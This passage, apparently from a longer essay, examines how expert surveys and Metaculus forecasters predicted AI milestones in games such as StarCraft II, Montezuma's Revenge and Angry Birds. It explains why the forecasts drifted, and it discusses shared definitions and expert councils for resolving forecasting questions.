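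Grace and colleagues found that the median forecast dates for the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys moved one year earlier on average. Because the surveys were about a year apart, the average predicted wait shortened by roughly two years. Forecasts moved earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11. The forecast date for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047.

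AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the respondents had all published at leading AI venues. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that the forecast date for machines outdoing people at everything moved earlier again, to 2042. In eight years, the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18.

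In the 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues found no statistically significant correlation between when respondents expected the milestones to be reached and when they expected human-level machine intelligence.

The people best placed to know whether a laboratory could solve Angry Birds in a year are also among the least likely to answer the surveys. The questions are about what the best-resourced laboratories could do, but in 2023 researchers in industry were only 61% as likely to respond as researchers overall. The latest survey's organisers think it probably underrepresents people at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where the survey finds its participants.

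### The Metaculus questions

On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, people predict when something will happen rather than when it will become feasible. They can revise their forecasts at any time, so the forecasts show how opinion changes between events.

| Event | Forecasters | Median estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Impressive defeat" of a StarCraft II professional | 258 | 8 August 2019 | 24 January 2019 |
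| Defeat of a top-ten StarCraft II player | 154 | After 30 November 2023 | Had not happened by 30 November 2023 |
| "Competency" in Montezuma's Revenge | 90 | June 2019 | Unresolved in November 2025 |
| Learning Montezuma's Revenge in under 30 minutes | 62 | 29 April 2026 (made in November 2025) | No public result found |
| Playing Angry Birds better than the best humans | 41 | 19 May 2026 (made in October 2025) | No public result found |

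The estimates for StarCraft and for competency in Montezuma's Revenge are the last ones before each question closed or resolved.

The Metaculus question *When will an AI system score an impressive defeat of a professional* resolved on the day DeepMind announced AlphaStar's wins. Forecasters had put about a quarter of their probability before 29 January 2019 and half after 8 August, so the event came early, but not absurdly so. According to a 2022 essay on Metaculus, the estimated date was 18 months away before the match that settled the question, and still six months away when the question resolved.

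The resolution date is the date of the announcement, but AlphaStar first beat a professional six weeks earlier, so the forecasts were less accurate than the official result suggests. The word "impressive" was also open to interpretation, and a strict judge might have required a match without AlphaStar's advantages in vision and speed.

After AlphaStar, forecasters went from being too cautious about StarCraft to being too optimistic. In November 2019, a few weeks after the *Nature* paper on AlphaStar, the Metaculus user SynthBioWpnsKill1GHum2050 (2019) set a higher standard with the question *When will an AI defeat one of the top-10 StarCraft 2 players?* The 2022 essay describes such a win as "perpetually 7 months away". No AI had achieved it when the question closed, four years after it opened.

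No program had an early success at Montezuma's Revenge by Metaculus' criteria. *When will an AI achieve competency in the Atari classic Montezuma's Revenge?* (2017) required a program to explore every room, which Go-Explore had not quite done, according to the 2022 essay. The question also limited practice to 50 million frames, or about 231 hours of play. Forecasting closed in August 2018 with a median of June 2019, so forecasters could not revise the estimate when that date passed. The question isn't due for final resolution until 2030.

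A question that opened in January 2021 cut the limit to 30 minutes. If this means playing time, a program gets 108,000 frames, less than 1/400 of the earlier allowance. In March 2025, Metaculus forecasters expected success in June 2025. By November, eight months later, their estimate had slipped ten months to late April 2026.

The 2022 essay examined whether AI progress had surprised Metaculus forecasters. It counted StarCraft as a surprise and predicted that Montezuma's Revenge probably would not be one. But it had no fixed definition of surprise, and it treated a forecast date moving closer as a sign of surprise. It also noted that good forecasters should be too early about as often as too late. Among the games, only AlphaStar's win clearly came earlier than forecast, and most of the misses since then have been forecasts that were too early.

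### Why success stayed a few months away

A forecaster can reasonably keep predicting that a milestone is the same number of months away. Suppose she thinks an AI has a 9.4% chance each month of beating a top-ten StarCraft player. The chance of no win within seven months is 0.906⁷, or about 50%, so her median is seven months away. If a month passes without a win and she still thinks the monthly chance is 9.4%, her median is again seven months away.

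If the monthly chance really were 9.4%, though, there would be only about a 5% chance of no win in 30 months, roughly the time from when the question opened to the 2022 essay. After that long without a win, she should conclude that the monthly chance is much lower.

Old forecasts can also assign probability to dates that have already passed. In March 2025, the Montezuma's Revenge forecast gave a 25% chance of success before July 2024, although that date had passed without success. It gave a 50% chance before June 2025 and a 75% chance before August 2026. If the probability is spread evenly between these dates, about 43% of it fell before March 2025.

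Removing the dates that had already passed leaves 57% of the probability. The new median splits this remainder in half, at the point where the original curve reaches about 72%, around June 2026. The displayed median was therefore a year too early for someone who accepted the rest of the forecast. The Angry Birds forecast had the same fault, with a quarter of its probability before 16 April 2025, which was already six months in the past.

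Each survey collected new answers rather than reusing old forecasts. The pooled median for Angry Birds was three years away in both 2016 and late 2019, though the later survey had almost entirely different respondents and a stricter standard. Researchers may just have meant "soon". The 2023 survey took a median of about 16 minutes, and the four milestone tasks were only part of it. That is enough time to form an impression of how hard a game looks, but not to find out how the latest programs did or whether anyone is still working on it.

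The accuracy of the forecasts may have depended most on whether anyone was still working on the task. DeepMind had little reason to keep improving AlphaStar after 2019, and no large laboratory seems to have made a serious attempt at Angry Birds. A task that looks three years away for a good team will still look that far away a decade later if no such team starts. Under the survey's definition of "feasible", respondents ignore whether anyone will work on the task, but Metaculus forecasters have to predict it.

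If the forecasters relied on old estimates, they could do better by updating them more often. If they misjudged laboratories' interest in the games, more technical knowledge wouldn't help much. If they underestimated the games' difficulty, their forecasts for other unsolved tasks may also be too optimistic. The dates alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, and all three could be partly true for StarCraft and Angry Birds, given the lack of serious attempts at them.

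### Shared definitions and expert judges

Parallel's *The AI Forecasting Dictionary* (2019) is a free collection of standard definitions meant to make questions about AI easier to write and resolve. Anyone can use it and help to improve it. *The AI Forecasting Dictionary* argues that careful wording takes a lot of time, and that each question writer was repeating work that others had already done.

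A writer uses the dictionary's terms and adds a tag with its version number. One of the dictionary's examples is the question of whether anyone will have trained a superhuman StarCraft program by 2025, using publicly available computing power that costs less than $10,000.

The tag after this example, "[ai-dict-v1.0.4]", means the judge should use the definitions in version 1.0.4. That version is imaginary, since the latest release is 0.3.0. Such tags are useful because an old question keeps its meaning even if someone later changes the definition of "superhuman".

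A fixed definition of "game-specific knowledge" with a version tag would have helped. A definition from 2016 might not have covered a language model that has read a guide to the game, but forecasters and judges would at least have agreed on which definition to apply. The question writer could then have asked a new question about language models instead of stretching the old one.

Someone would still have had to choose the definition, and many cases are borderline, such as Go-Explore's program for reading the explorer's position, DyMoDreamer's special setting for Freeway and AlphaStar's recordings of human play. A broad definition would exclude all three, while a narrow one might allow everything except hand-written tactics. Both would be clear, but they would measure different things.

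Terraform and Goldhaber also introduced an AI Forecasting Resolution Council, a group of researchers with technical knowledge of AI, to make more questions suitable for forecasting. Expert judges can settle questions that simple rules can't. A council could have examined whether Agent57 used game-specific knowledge, or whether 57 games were enough, and given one verdict for everyone scoring the survey to use. That verdict would still have been uncertain, because the council would have had to choose between standards like the ones Grace and Levermore each explained.

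Definitions and councils don't help much when nobody tries to solve a game. Levermore suggested asking about what has happened, as Zhang and colleagues did in 2019, because such forecasts are easier to check, but their answers depend even more on what laboratories decide to do. The $10,000 limit in the dictionary's StarCraft example might partly solve this problem. A university group or a determined hobbyist could afford that amount, so the date would depend less on whether DeepMind returned to the game.
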